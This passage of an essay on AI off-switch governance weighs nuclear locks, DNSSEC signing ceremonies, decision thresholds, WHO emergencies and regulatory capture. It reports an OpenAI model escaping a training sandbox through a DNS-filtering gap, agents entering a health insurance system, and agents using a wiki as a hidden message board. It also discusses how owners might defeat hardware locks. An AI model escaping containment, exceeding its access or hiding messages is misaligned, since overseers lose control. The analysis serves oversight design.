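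The president alone decides whether to use those American weapons. Officers must confirm that an order really comes from the president, but no minister, general or member of Congress has a formal veto, so the two-person rule applies at every level except the highest. The usual justification is speed. Blair (1992) wrote in *Break-up of the U.S.S.R* that plans to launch on warning of an attack might give leaders only five or ten minutes to decide.

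The Soviet Union took the opposite approach, with safeguards that became stricter towards the top of the hierarchy. In Blair's account, using nuclear weapons normally required the unanimous consent and active participation of the president, the defence minister, the chief of the general staff and the commanders of the nuclear forces. The Soviets reasoned that a rogue officer might fire one weapon but a rogue leader could fire thousands. During the attempted coup of August 1991, the system was "compromised and degraded" but still prevented unauthorised use. Blair concedes that no safeguard can reliably withstand widespread collusion at the top.

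Buterin's rule also requires unanimity, but for the routine act of keeping machines running. The Soviet principle supports his rule if running advanced AI is more dangerous than stopping the world's data centres. If stopping them is more dangerous, the principle supports requiring several holders to agree before a halt.

### Ukraine's inherited weapons

The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 left Ukraine with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* lists 1,900 strategic warheads, 176 intercontinental missiles, 44 bombers and at least 2,650 smaller tactical weapons. Moscow removed the tactical weapons by May 1992. The strategic weapons stayed in Ukraine longer, but the Russian general staff held the codes to unlock them. During a halt, data-centre owners would similarly have the machines in their buildings but not the keys to them.

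President Boris Yeltsin of Russia agreed to obtain permission from the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan before launching any nuclear weapon. This gave Ukraine a formal veto, but Russia could still physically launch without Ukraine's permission. Ukraine then acquired what Blair calls a "primitive physical veto". Its president could cut communications at a rocket army headquarters in Vinnytsia, through which Moscow's orders normally passed. This veto was also unreliable, because Moscow could bypass the headquarters in an emergency.

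Ukraine also gained influence over the people who looked after the weapons. By autumn 1992 it was paying the missile forces' support staff, controlling their promotions and requiring them to swear allegiance. The Belfer Center's *Budapest Memorandum at 25*, by Mariana Budjeryn and Matthew Bunn, reports that in mid-1993 many missile units in Ukraine took Ukrainian military oaths, including some with custody of the warheads. This did not give Ukraine the codes, but it would have made an attempt to defeat the locks much easier. A data centre's owner would have similar influence over its technicians from the start, because it would pay their salaries.

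Estimates of how long the locks would last varied. Senior Russian officers told TIME that Ukraine was trying to break the codes and would need six months to a year. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023) cites Western analysts who thought Ukraine could break the codes and gain full operational control within 12 to 18 months. The Russian officers were especially worried about roughly 500 cruise missiles and bombs carried by aircraft. This fits Blair's observation that many air-launched cruise missiles had poor locks, with the main safeguard on the container or launcher rather than the weapon. An owner trying to break into AI hardware would likewise start with the oldest or most weakly protected chips.

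According to Blair, technical safeguards foil circumvention "for only a finite length of time". Buterin wants a pause of one or two years. If owners began trying to bypass the lock on the day of the halt and needed 12 to 18 months, the lock would hold for all of a one-year pause and at least half of a two-year one. But owners would have had the chips for years before the halt and could practise on a few without anyone noticing. They could also ruin some chips while learning, whereas Ukraine could not casually experiment on warheads.

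Expertise shortens the delay further. Ukraine lacked parts of a nuclear weapons programme, but its factories had built some of the missiles, and Budjeryn and Bunn judge that it could have developed the missing parts fairly quickly. Some of the largest owners of AI hardware know their equipment even better. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips, so it would know the lock as well as anyone.

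Defeating the locks wouldn't have given Ukraine a useful arsenal straight away. The Arms Control Association's *Inheriting the Bomb* notes that the warheads needed regular maintenance by Russian enterprises. In the Arms Control Association interview *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances*, Budjeryn adds that the Soviet Union had designed the force for its own purposes, so Ukraine would have had to reshape it. An unlocked AI chip, by contrast, would be useful at once. Its owner would eventually need spare parts and replacements, but probably not within a two-year halt.

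Ukraine gave the weapons up before anyone found out how long the locks would last. The United States had threatened it with isolation, and Russia had threatened its oil and gas supplies. According to *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), Ukraine's negotiators also asked how it would be paid for the uranium in the warheads and who would pay to destroy the missiles. Ukraine got fuel for its reactors, American money for dismantling, and a promise from Russia, the United States and Britain in December 1994 to respect its borders. The last warheads left in 1996. Russia broke its promise by annexing Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

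Having nuclear weapons on its territory gave Ukraine bargaining power even though it couldn't use them. A government with locked data centres on its territory could similarly offer to leave the locks alone in return for money or concessions. Ukraine was poor, newly independent and keen to join international institutions, so outsiders could put heavy pressure on it. They would have much less influence over the United States or China. Any government that remembers what happened to Ukraine would want more than a written assurance before it gave up hardware.

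### How engineers sign the internet's root

The internet's Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as web addresses into the numbers that computers use to find each other. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures that let computers detect forged answers. The signatures form a chain that starts with a single key for the "root zone", the directory at the top of the system. ICANN, a Californian nonprofit, manages this key through its IANA staff. Its signing ceremonies are the nearest civilian equivalent to Buterin's proposal, because a group must jointly keep producing signatures that expire.

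The ceremonies normally take place four times a year, in secure rooms in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Each site has its own seven "crypto officers," and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of them to activate the device that contains the key. Another seven people hold shares of a recovery key, and any five of them can restore the system if both sites can no longer use their copies. None of the 21 may be affiliated with ICANN, its subsidiary or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone.

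IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists all 21 representatives, who come from 17 countries, along with 12 backups. The recovery group includes a Chinese engineer and two Americans, and a Russian served as a crypto officer until 2023. Citizens of rival powers have helped guard the same key for years, but they volunteered as individual experts, and their governments didn't appoint them.

The ceremony also has a two-person rule, and an independent auditor attends. Three officers are enough, but according to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* the organisers always try to have at least four. The device can destroy its key if it detects tampering, as a participant explains in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025).

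Each officer keeps a metal key to a safe deposit box at the site, and the box contains a smartcard that helps to activate the device. All the smartcards have the same PIN, 11223344, which is published in the policy. This is less careless than setting a missile's code to eight zeros, because the site relies on the boxes, safes, cameras and witnesses to keep people out, rather than on the PIN.

### A jammed safe and a pandemic

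On 11 February 2020, the day before the fortieth ceremony, staff in El Segundo found that the lock on one of the safes had failed. In *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020), IANA announced the delay and promised service would continue. According to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020), a locksmith drilled for 20 hours while staff took turns guarding the room. On 15 February, Davies reported in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* (2020) that the safe was open and the ceremony could begin that afternoon, California time. The ceremony was three days late, the first delay in ten years.

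The delay did no harm because the ceremony was producing signatures for a quarter that began in April. ICANN could also have moved the ceremony to the duplicate site in Virginia. If a holder in Buterin's scheme waited until the last day to sign each week, a three-day fault would stop most of the world's advanced AI. The scheme would need a second site and some spare time before each deadline.

The pandemic was harder to deal with, because the officers lived in different countries and couldn't travel. In its minutes of 16 April 2020, ICANN (2020) set out four options: hold the ceremony as planned, use only representatives based in the United States, hold it with a minimal local staff, or suspend signing and persuade network operators around the world to turn off DNSSEC checks. The board warned that DNS lookups would fail globally in July if ICANN did nothing.

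ICANN chose the third option. On 23 April seven people met in El Segundo. Four officers had sent their metal keys to ICANN staff in tamper-evident bags and took part by video. The group produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three. It was unclear when travel would resume, so ICANN repeated the arrangement the following February, again with nine months of signatures, as Pavez (2020) announced.

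ICANN had discussed the plan with the officers, who were broadly supportive. But its first description of the idea, in March, included the possibility of drilling open the deposit boxes. Myasoedov (2020) objected on an operators' mailing list that using the credentials without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in them. ICANN's staff control the building and could drill the boxes, so the officers can prevent little. They are better understood as witnesses who would make misuse hard to hide. Buterin's key holders would need exclusive control of their keys, because witnessing misuse would not let them stop a machine.

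Signing in advance also shifts the power to refuse from the signers to whoever stores the signatures. ICANN stored the extra signatures and released them each quarter, so the officers' consent in April 2020 covered the root until the end of March 2021. If the holders of an off switch signed 39 weeks ahead during a pandemic or a war, they could no longer cause a halt by refusing to sign, but whoever stored the signatures could cause one by withholding them. A government that seized the signatures could keep dangerous hardware running for nine months.

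### Where the comparison breaks

Nobody notices a missing nuclear code on a peaceful day, which is why governments can accept locks that err on the side of refusal. A missing signature for AI hardware would interrupt hospitals, banks and companies as soon as the last authorisation ran out. People would therefore constantly press the key holders to keep signing, and engineers would add safeguards against accidental lapses, which would also make a deliberate halt harder.

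The root key, whose signatures also expire, is the better guide here. The first three options in ICANN's 2020 plan were all ways to keep signing, and the fourth applied only if there was "no conceivable way" to use the key. The plan did not cover officers who thought the root should not be signed. On 28 February 2022 Ukraine asked ICANN to remove Russia's domains from the root. ICANN refused two days later, saying that its role was to keep the internet working. Its record since 2010 is good evidence that a modest organisation can meet a signing schedule for years, but not that it would withhold a signature when it should.

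Network operators who stop trusting the root key can also leave ICANN's system, by turning off the checks or installing a different key. Because ICANN depends on their voluntary cooperation, it has to change keys slowly. It generated the present root key in April 2024, published it in January 2025 and began signing with it only on 11 October 2026, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. The chips for an off switch have to resist tampering by their owners, so owners couldn't opt out if a key holder became corrupt. The holder would therefore need to be far more trustworthy than ICANN has to be.

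Nuclear keys are held by one state or by close allies. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946, but the plan never took effect. No nuclear power has given a rival or an international body a veto over its arsenal. Russia came closest to doing so with Yeltsin's promise to three former Soviet republics, but it kept the ability to break that promise.

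Governments might give up more control over AI hardware than over nuclear weapons, because most of the hardware is commercial and a universal signature requirement would restrict their rivals too. A Soviet veto over American missiles, by contrast, would have left Soviet missiles ready to fire.

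## On what evidence should a signature be withheld, and who decides?

A key holder that nobody can force to sign still has to know when to refuse. Buterin's advice to look for "warning signs" doesn't settle how strong the signs should be or how many false alarms are acceptable.

### When a halt is worth its cost

A holder can compare the expected loss that a halt would prevent with the cost of halting. Let p be the probability of catastrophe if the hardware keeps running, r the share of that risk that a halt would remove, L the loss in a catastrophe, and C the cost of halting. The holder should withhold its signature when p × r × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/(r × L).

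Suppose, for illustration, that a long halt costs $5 trillion, that a catastrophe costs $1,000 trillion (roughly eight years of the world's economic output), and that r is 0.3. The threshold is then 5/(0.3 × 1,000), or about 1.7%, so a holder that is 98% sure there will be no catastrophe should still stop the hardware.

Most of those who would bear C don't decide whether to halt. A halt would hurt AI companies and their investors first, then the hospitals, banks and other businesses that rely on them. The key holder would lose little unless its funders retaliated. A catastrophe would hurt everybody, including people in countries with no large data centres. But the people saved by a successful halt would never know it, while companies that lost billions could say exactly how much. A holder that depends on the AI powers for money will therefore hear far more about C than about L. A compensation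 fund, with contributions from all the countries a halt protects, would make it easier to withhold a signature.

Money is also a poor measure of some of the losses. If L counted only the eight billion people now alive, at $1 million each, it would be $8,000 trillion and the threshold would fall to 0.2%. At $10 million each, which is below the figure US agencies use, the threshold would be 0.02%. Anyone who accepted that value and thought the ordinary risk was 0.1% a week would never sign. They should support a standing ban like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, because a switch held in reserve makes sense only if the usual risk is below the threshold. Deaths belong in C as well, since a long halt would interrupt medical work that depends on AI and delay new treatments.

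### One system or all of them

The British government rejected a domestic kill switch in September 2026 on the grounds that r would be small. Blocking models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere", a spokesperson told the BBC, as quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made much the same point about superintelligence built in the United States. This is a good objection to relying on a national switch for defence against foreign models, but the switch could still stop a dangerous system in a British data centre. The objection would largely not apply to a switch that covered most of the world's hardware, but that switch would cost vastly more to use.

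For that reason, an all-or-nothing halt needs stronger evidence. Suppose stopping one company's system would cost $20 billion and remove 20% of the risk. With L still at $1,000 trillion, that is worth doing if p exceeds 0.01%. Stopping everything would cost another $4.98 trillion and remove 30% of the risk, only ten percentage points more. The extra step is worth taking only if p exceeds about 5%. That is 500 times the threshold for stopping one system, and three times the threshold for a holder who can only stop everything.

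The threshold depends on whether anybody knows where the danger is. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that blocking internet addresses or cutting off a customer could deal with someone misusing a commercial model. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once. In that case, a targeted shutdown might remove almost none of the risk, and the threshold for a global halt would return to about 1.7%. Before refusing to sign, key holders should therefore have to ask whether a single company or government is able and willing to stop the system.

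### What an alarm is worth

A holder also needs a way to estimate how likely it is that a warning is real. Suppose that 0.1% of weeks are dangerous, and that an alarm sounds in 90% of dangerous weeks and 5% of safe ones. Over 100,000 weeks, it would sound in 90 of the 100 dangerous weeks and 4,995 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, or about 1.8%, would be real.

People tend to expect a much higher figure from such an accurate alarm because they overlook how rare the danger is. The table shows how further evidence changes the figure.

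| Evidence in a given week | Probability of real danger |
|---|---|
| None yet | 0.1% |
| One alarm, with no other available | 1.8% |
| Two independent alarms, both sounding | 24% |
| Two alarms, where the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 3.1% |
| Three independent alarms, only one sounding | 0.02% |
| Three independent alarms, two sounding | 3.3% |

At the 1.7% threshold, one alarm is just enough to justify a global halt. But a holder that acted on every such alarm would halt the world's AI by mistake two or three times a year, and about 98% of its halts would be mistakes. Governments would probably take the switch away long before the holder stopped a real danger. The harm of a false alarm should include that risk, which raises the threshold.

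Waiting for a second test is usually better than halting at the first alarm. On the figures above, halting at once has an expected net gain of about $0.3 trillion. Waiting a week for an independent test raises that to about $4 trillion, even with a 10% chance that the delay makes a halt useless, because the second test prevents most of the mistaken halts. Halting at once would be better only if that chance were above 87%, as it might be if an AI system were already copying itself between data centres.

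A short halt during the second test might be even better, because it removes the danger of waiting. With the same 10% chance, a week's halt would be worth up to about $480 billion. A two-year halt costing $5 trillion averages about $48 billion a week, although the first week would probably cost more. This strengthens the case for letting one holder halt the hardware for two weeks.

The fifth row of the table shows the risk of letting a single body impose a long halt. If three holders have equally good alarms and only one sounds, the danger is less likely than before anyone looked, because the two silent alarms outweigh the one that sounded. Even if the danger were so hard to detect that each alarm caught only 40% of real cases, its probability would be about 0.3%, still below the threshold. Holders should therefore share their evidence before refusing to sign. But the two silent alarms mean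 little if their holders haven't examined the same system, or if the third holder has intelligence that it can't show them.

### Compute, tests and incidents

Nobody knows the error rates of real AI alarms, since no catastrophe has yet occurred to measure them against. One response is to set the triggers in advance, so that the holders don't have to estimate probabilities during a crisis.

Al Ramiah and colleagues want the main trigger to be the amount of computing used in training. It is easy to measure, it applies before a model exists, and it doesn't require anyone to predict how the model might fail. They argue that tests of dangerous capabilities miss dangers nobody thought to test for. They would use broad capability tests only to update the threshold. If a model matched the previous best performance with less computing, an expert panel would lower the threshold, keeping a large safety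 margin because the tests are imprecise.

A limit of this kind suits a permanent rule about which training runs may start much better than it suits an emergency switch. One figure that Al Ramiah and colleagues mention is 10²⁵ FLOP, which dozens of existing models exceed. A holder that stopped all the world's hardware whenever a run crossed such a line would have done so years ago, without learning whether the model was dangerous.

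Capability tests are more direct evidence of danger. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that by 1 December two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest of these, without human help, in every run they completed. That network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

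GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. But as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The tests measured what the models could do when told to attack. A key holder would also need to know how likely they are to attack without permission, and whether anyone could then stop them.

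Britain's National Cyber Security Centre treated the result as a reason to improve defences and told organisations to reassess their resilience, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. That was reasonable, because other developers' models will probably pass the same test soon. Once every leading model passes, the result no longer distinguishes a dangerous week from an ordinary one. A trigger based on the test would then either stop the hardware permanently or have to move to a harder test, and someone would still have to use discretion in choosing that test.

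The third kind of trigger is a system that has actually escaped control. On 20 September an OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in DNS filtering (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*). OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed and staff ended the run by hand only after two and a half hours, according to a Beijing newspaper report (罗, 2026, *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*).

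OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, its second such pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Neither phrase describes a test that an outsider could apply. The company used its own judgement about when to stop and when to start again.

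The pause shows that a leading company will sometimes stop expensive work because of an incident that did little damage, but not that the incident justified a global halt. Staff knew which run was responsible and ended it days before a missing weekly signature could have had any effect. OpenAI has since shortened its response further with a mechanism, described in November, that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A global switch would matter only if a company couldn't or wouldn't stop its own system.

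Incidents are also too common for each one to trigger a global halt automatically. By mid-September OpenAI had found about 24 cases of agents misbehaving, Luo reported, and it was still looking. A usable trigger would have to specify how serious an incident must be, such as a model running outside its developer's control for more than a day. If the model was good at hiding, people might not know when it had left that control.

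### Evidence that companies control

A key holder in September 2026 would have learned of OpenAI's escape mainly from OpenAI. The company announced the pause on 26 September, six days after the incident. A holder that relied on public news could have signed in the meantime without knowing anything was wrong.

Other disclosures took much longer. According to 罗, Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI had waited until September to report that one of its agents had entered a national health insurance system in June. In another case, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while they worked on tasks. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that OpenAI apparently knew about this for many months before it became public.

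Test results depend on companies too. In late September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Britain's institute would not get to test new models from either company, and that Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month. The institute published its results on GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks later, so OpenAI did cooperate on that model. But an outsider can't switch off the safeguards of a model that runs on the company's servers, and a company that is free to refuse tests may block those most likely to embarrass it. At the end of November, the British government was still relying on persuasion. The Prime Minister's Office said that Andy Burnham had "asked" AI companies to be transparent and was offering them the institute's help with evaluation.

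A key holder could still learn something without the companies' consent. It could test released models with their safeguards on, examine models whose weights are free to download, and collect reports from victims such as Hugging Face. Employees might talk to it, and friendly governments might share intelligence. But it would learn more about products already in use than about unreleased models, which may pose the greatest danger.

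Withholding a signature until a company admitted inspectors would punish every other company too, and a refusal to admit them would be weak evidence of danger, since firms have commercial reasons for secrecy. It would be better to make access a condition of owning the hardware. The treaty that created the switch could require every operator of a large data centre to report serious incidents within a day and to give the holders' inspectors access to unreleased models. National governments would have to enforce this against their own companies.

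Even full access would leave much doubt. In a letter of 29 November to Burnham, the AI Security Institute (2026) warned that there is no known way to make a model consistently act as its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that present safety techniques will work on more capable systems (both passages quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). Holders could therefore never sign if they required proof of safety, and would almost always sign if they needed proof of danger to refuse, so it matters that they agree on a probability, such as 1.7% or 5%, that falls well short of proof in either direction.

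### How the WHO declares an emergency

The World Health Organization (WHO) has long experience of declaring emergencies on incomplete evidence. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, its Director-General takes advice from a committee of outside experts and then decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". The affected country may present its case to the committee, and at least one member should be an expert whom that country nominated. The Director-General can then issue recommendations. These lapse after three months unless renewed, and no government has to follow them.

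The Ebola epidemic in West Africa became public in March 2014. Internal documents published by the Associated Press a year later showed that in early June senior WHO officials had discussed declaring an emergency. They worried about angering the countries concerned, damaging their economies and disrupting the pilgrimage to Mecca. The WHO's emergency committee first met on 6 August, and Director-General Margaret Chan declared an emergency two days later, when nearly 1,000 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000. An independent panel under Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam, criticised the delay and suggested an intermediate level of alert.

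In terms of the decision rule, the officials gave C a lot of weight. They may also have remembered the 2009 swine flu pandemic, after which critics accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger. But a declaration is far less disruptive than a halt to the world's AI, and the WHO can't enforce it, so key holders would have much stronger reasons to hesitate.

The committee on the new coronavirus met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split roughly in half. Several members thought it too early to declare an emergency, given the "restrictive and binary nature" of a declaration. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus did not declare one. The committee met again on 30 January, when confirmed cases had risen from under 600 to nearly 8,000. Almost all members now favoured a declaration, and Tedros made it the same day, but many governments did little for another month.

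A committee that votes on whether something is an emergency will tend to act only when most of its members believe it is, but under the 1.7% threshold it should act at a much lower probability. If half of a group of competent experts think a danger is real, its probability is almost certainly well above 2%, so a divided committee should count as a strong reason to halt. The chair of an AI committee should ask each member for a probability and compare the results with a threshold fixed beforehand. Experts can't reliably tell a 1% risk from a 3% one, but they would at least be estimating the probability on which the decision depends.

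The WHO's rules let its Director-General declare an emergency even when most of the advisory committee disagrees. In July 2022 Tedros declared one over mpox, although nine committee members opposed it and six supported it. MIRI's draft gives its own Director-General a comparable emergency power for thirty days. How much good such a power does depends heavily on who holds the office and whom they fear.

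### Lines drawn in advance

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, treats Covid-19 as the example to avoid. Governments disagreed about where the virus came from and which experts to believe, and the WHO had no power to make them cooperate. The paper argues that the response to the 2008 financial crisis was more effective, partly because the crisis harmed the major powers alike and because institutions with recognised expertise already existed.

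One proposal is for governments to agree on "red lines", meaning AI risks that all of them consider unacceptable, and write these into draft treaties before a crisis, because nobody will have time to negotiate from scratch once it comes. The precedent given is a 2016 agreement to phase down HFC refrigerants, for which a US-led draft had been ready for years. The proposal also calls for each government to define the conditions that would activate its emergency powers, subject to democratic control, and to give its AI security institute a formal role in a crisis.

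Another advantage of agreeing early is that governments would choose the red lines before they knew whose model would cross them. Once an American or Chinese model had crossed one, its government would have an obvious interest in interpreting the line leniently. But Wilkinson and colleagues expect serious cooperation to become possible only after a crisis has made inaction too harmful, and a switch meant to prevent an irreversible catastrophe has to work before the first one. They also leave the content of the red lines to negotiators, and a line precise enough to settle arguments could miss a kind of failure nobody foresaw.

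A mixture of fixed triggers and expert judgement would reduce both problems. In ordinary weeks, an official of each key holder would sign. If a listed event occurred, such as two independent teams confirming that a model was operating beyond its developer's control, the official would need approval from the holder's expert committee for each signature. If the committee couldn't agree, the hardware would stop for a week or two while others checked the evidence. The committee could also decide to convene over something that wasn't on the list. Because a trigger would only transfer the decision to the committee, negotiators could set the threshold fairly low without causing a halt every few months.

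The experts can estimate p and r, but they shouldn't also choose the threshold. L and C depend on how people value lives, lost income and future generations, and expertise in AI gives no special authority on that. Governments, or a citizens' assembly of the kind Landemore proposes, could set the threshold when they created the switch and review it every few years.

The three holders would have to use the same threshold for withholding a signature, since under the unanimity rule the lowest threshold would otherwise apply to all of them. They should still keep separate expert committees, so that a single mistake couldn't lead all three to sign.

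## How do firms and states capture bodies of this kind?

Even with good evidence and an agreed threshold, a key holder could sign when it should refuse, because a company or government had won over its decision-makers. Capture happens when a body's decisions shift steadily towards the interests of a firm, industry or state and away from its mandate. It usually works through money, jobs and familiarity, unlike coercion, which works through threats and calls for different defences.

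### Routes to capture

In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and use it for their own benefit. According to ProMarket's (2021) summary, he reasoned that a few producers each have a great deal at stake, so they have reason to organise, lobby, finance campaigns and offer officials jobs later, while consumers each lose little and rarely organise. A halt to AI would concentrate losses on a few firms and spread gains across the public, much as in Stigler's account.

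Officials can also come to side with an industry without being rewarded for it. They may depend on companies for information, or have worked for them. After years of talking mainly to an industry's engineers, they may come to share the engineers' idea of what is normal. Rules against bribery don't prevent this, because the officials hold their views sincerely.

In AI, the same few companies could capture a key holder by any of these routes, because they control most of the evidence and employ most of the experts a key holder would want to recruit. An expert who hoped to return to one of these companies would have a reason to avoid becoming known as the person who stopped the industry.

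### Proving it

According to *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), anyone alleging capture should state what the public interest required, in a form that others could show to be wrong. They should then show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry deliberately did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the change. Critics often allege capture on weaker grounds, simply because a decision pleased an industry.

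In an 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He expected the commission to take the railways' view increasingly as it aged. This was only a prediction, though scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture.

By this standard, a key holder that kept signing after an alarm would not count as captured just because its decision pleased AI companies. Most alarms would probably be false. An accuser would have to show that the holder had quietly applied a higher threshold than the agreed one, and that the companies had caused it to do so.

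Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, which leaves a regulator less useful but still better than none, from strong capture, which makes it worse than none. Suppose the agreed threshold for using the switch was a 1.7% chance of catastrophe, but lobbyists persuaded the holder to wait for 10%. The holder would be weakly captured, because it would miss some dangers but could still stop an obvious one. If it would approve anything, and governments neglected other precautions because they relied on it, it would be strongly captured, and the world would be better off without the switch.

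Activists, as well as industry, could capture such a body. Carpenter and Moss mention activists who value safety more highly than the public does. A key holder staffed mainly by people who expect advanced AI to kill everyone might halt the hardware on evidence below the threshold.

### The price of a vote

The best measurements of how states influence an international body come from the ten temporary seats on the UN Security Council. Countries hold these seats for two years and can't serve two terms in a row, so economists can compare the aid a country receives while it has a vote with the aid it receives before and afterwards. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) makes this comparison for developing countries, using US aid from 1946 to 2001 and UN aid from 1960 to 2001, and controls for worldwide changes in aid and lasting differences between countries.

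US aid to a country rose by an average of 59% when it joined the UN Security Council. The increase was nearly 170% in the busiest third of years, measured by how many New York Times articles mentioned the Council, and there was essentially none in the quietest third. Countries begin campaigning for seats years ahead and can't know which crises will come up, so the value of the vote is the most likely explanation for the difference. UN aid rose by only 8% on average, which could be chance, but by 53% in the busiest years. UNICEF, whose directors had all been American, seemed to account for most of the increase in UN aid. The typical member received an extra $16 million a year from the United States, or $45 million in a busy year.

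Extra aid doesn't prove that anyone changed a vote. Dreher, Lang and colleagues came closer in *Bilateral or Multilateral?* (2021) by collecting every member's votes on 2,530 UN Security Council decisions between 1946 and 2015. Temporary members that voted with the United States all year received about 42% more US aid, and about 51% more in loans from both the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. Members that disagreed even once received no statistically significant increase, although for the World Bank this difference between the two groups could be chance. The United States tended to reward friendly countries directly and unfriendly ones through the IMF and the World Bank, where American voters were less likely to notice.

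The IMF also offered Council members easier terms. *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2013) examined 314 loan arrangements with 101 countries and found that Council members had to meet about 30% fewer conditions. *Global horse trading*, an earlier paper, found that members were more likely to have an IMF programme. The evidence on the World Bank is less consistent, since *Development aid and international politics* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2009) found that members got more projects but not larger loans. Money may also help states win a seat, since *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) found that states that give more foreign aid are more likely to be elected.

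These prices are tiny compared with what a halt would cost. On a fifteen-seat council like the one in the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, eight votes make a majority when everyone is present. At $90 million each, double the busy-year figure to allow for inflation, those votes would cost $720 million a year, or about 1.5% of the earlier estimate for one week of a two-year halt. Countries would surely ask for more once they knew the stakes, but the buyer could pay many times the old price and still save money. A company could contribute by offering a poor country a data centre.

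### Changing the numbers at the World Bank

A body can also give in to pressure without being paid. The World Bank's *Doing Business* reports ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. After staff reported irregularities in 2020, the Bank hired a law firm to investigate. The firm's report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), drew on 80,000 documents and more than three dozen interviews.

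In 2017 the World Bank was asking its members, including China, for more capital. Chinese officials complained repeatedly that the Bank's Doing Business rankings overlooked their reforms, and the draft of the next report put China 85th, down from 78th. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, had staff calculate China's rank if Hong Kong's data counted as China's, and the result was 70th. According to the inquiry, the chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, then took charge of the effort to raise China's ranking. Staff found three data points about which there could be some "reasonable question", changed them, and returned China to 78th.

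Georgieva, who was head of the IMF by the time the findings came out, said she disagreed "fundamentally" with them, as quoted in Fox Business' *World Bank cancels flagship 'doing business' report after investigation*. The IMF's board reviewed the matter and kept her in her post. Machen and colleagues found no proof that Kim had ordered the changes, and they did not accuse Chinese officials of anything improper. The World Bank discontinued the *Doing Business* reports.

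This case meets only part of Carpenter and Moss's standard. The numbers clearly moved in favour of an important shareholder, but the inquiry didn't show that the shareholder had arranged it. Managers seem to have acted on what they expected China to want. A key holder in the middle of budget talks with Washington or Beijing could do the same. Without lying, its experts could lower their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 3% to 1% by making a few defensible changes to their assumptions, and the holder would then sign.

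The inquiry also found that staff went along because they feared for their jobs, and some on short contracts feared losing the right to stay in the United States. Few of the rules were in writing, so nobody could point to one that a manager was breaking. In the 2020 report, staff moved Saudi Arabia past Jordan to the top of a list of improvers, and the investigators thought this was partly because the Bank had large contracts to advise the Saudi government. A key holder should therefore not sell services to anyone whose machines it might stop.

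### Tobacco and shipping

Tobacco companies set out to weaken the World Health Organization (WHO), and American lawsuits later forced them to release the documents that prove it. An expert committee under Thomas Zeltner, a Swiss health official, described the campaign in the WHO's *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (2000). In 1988, Philip Morris executives met in Boca Raton, Florida, and drew up a plan against 26 threats to the industry, with the WHO's tobacco programme first on the list.

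The tobacco companies paid consultants who were working for the WHO at the time and hired some of its former officials. They tried to get the WHO's tobacco budget cut. They lobbied another UN agency, the Food and Agriculture Organization, to stress tobacco's economic value as a crop, and secretly funded scientists to dispute a study of passive smoking. The committee concluded that some, but not all, of these efforts had influenced the WHO. Philip Morris and British American Tobacco said the committee had misrepresented their past activities, according to NNBW's *U.N. study denounces tobacco industry campaign against smoking curbs*.

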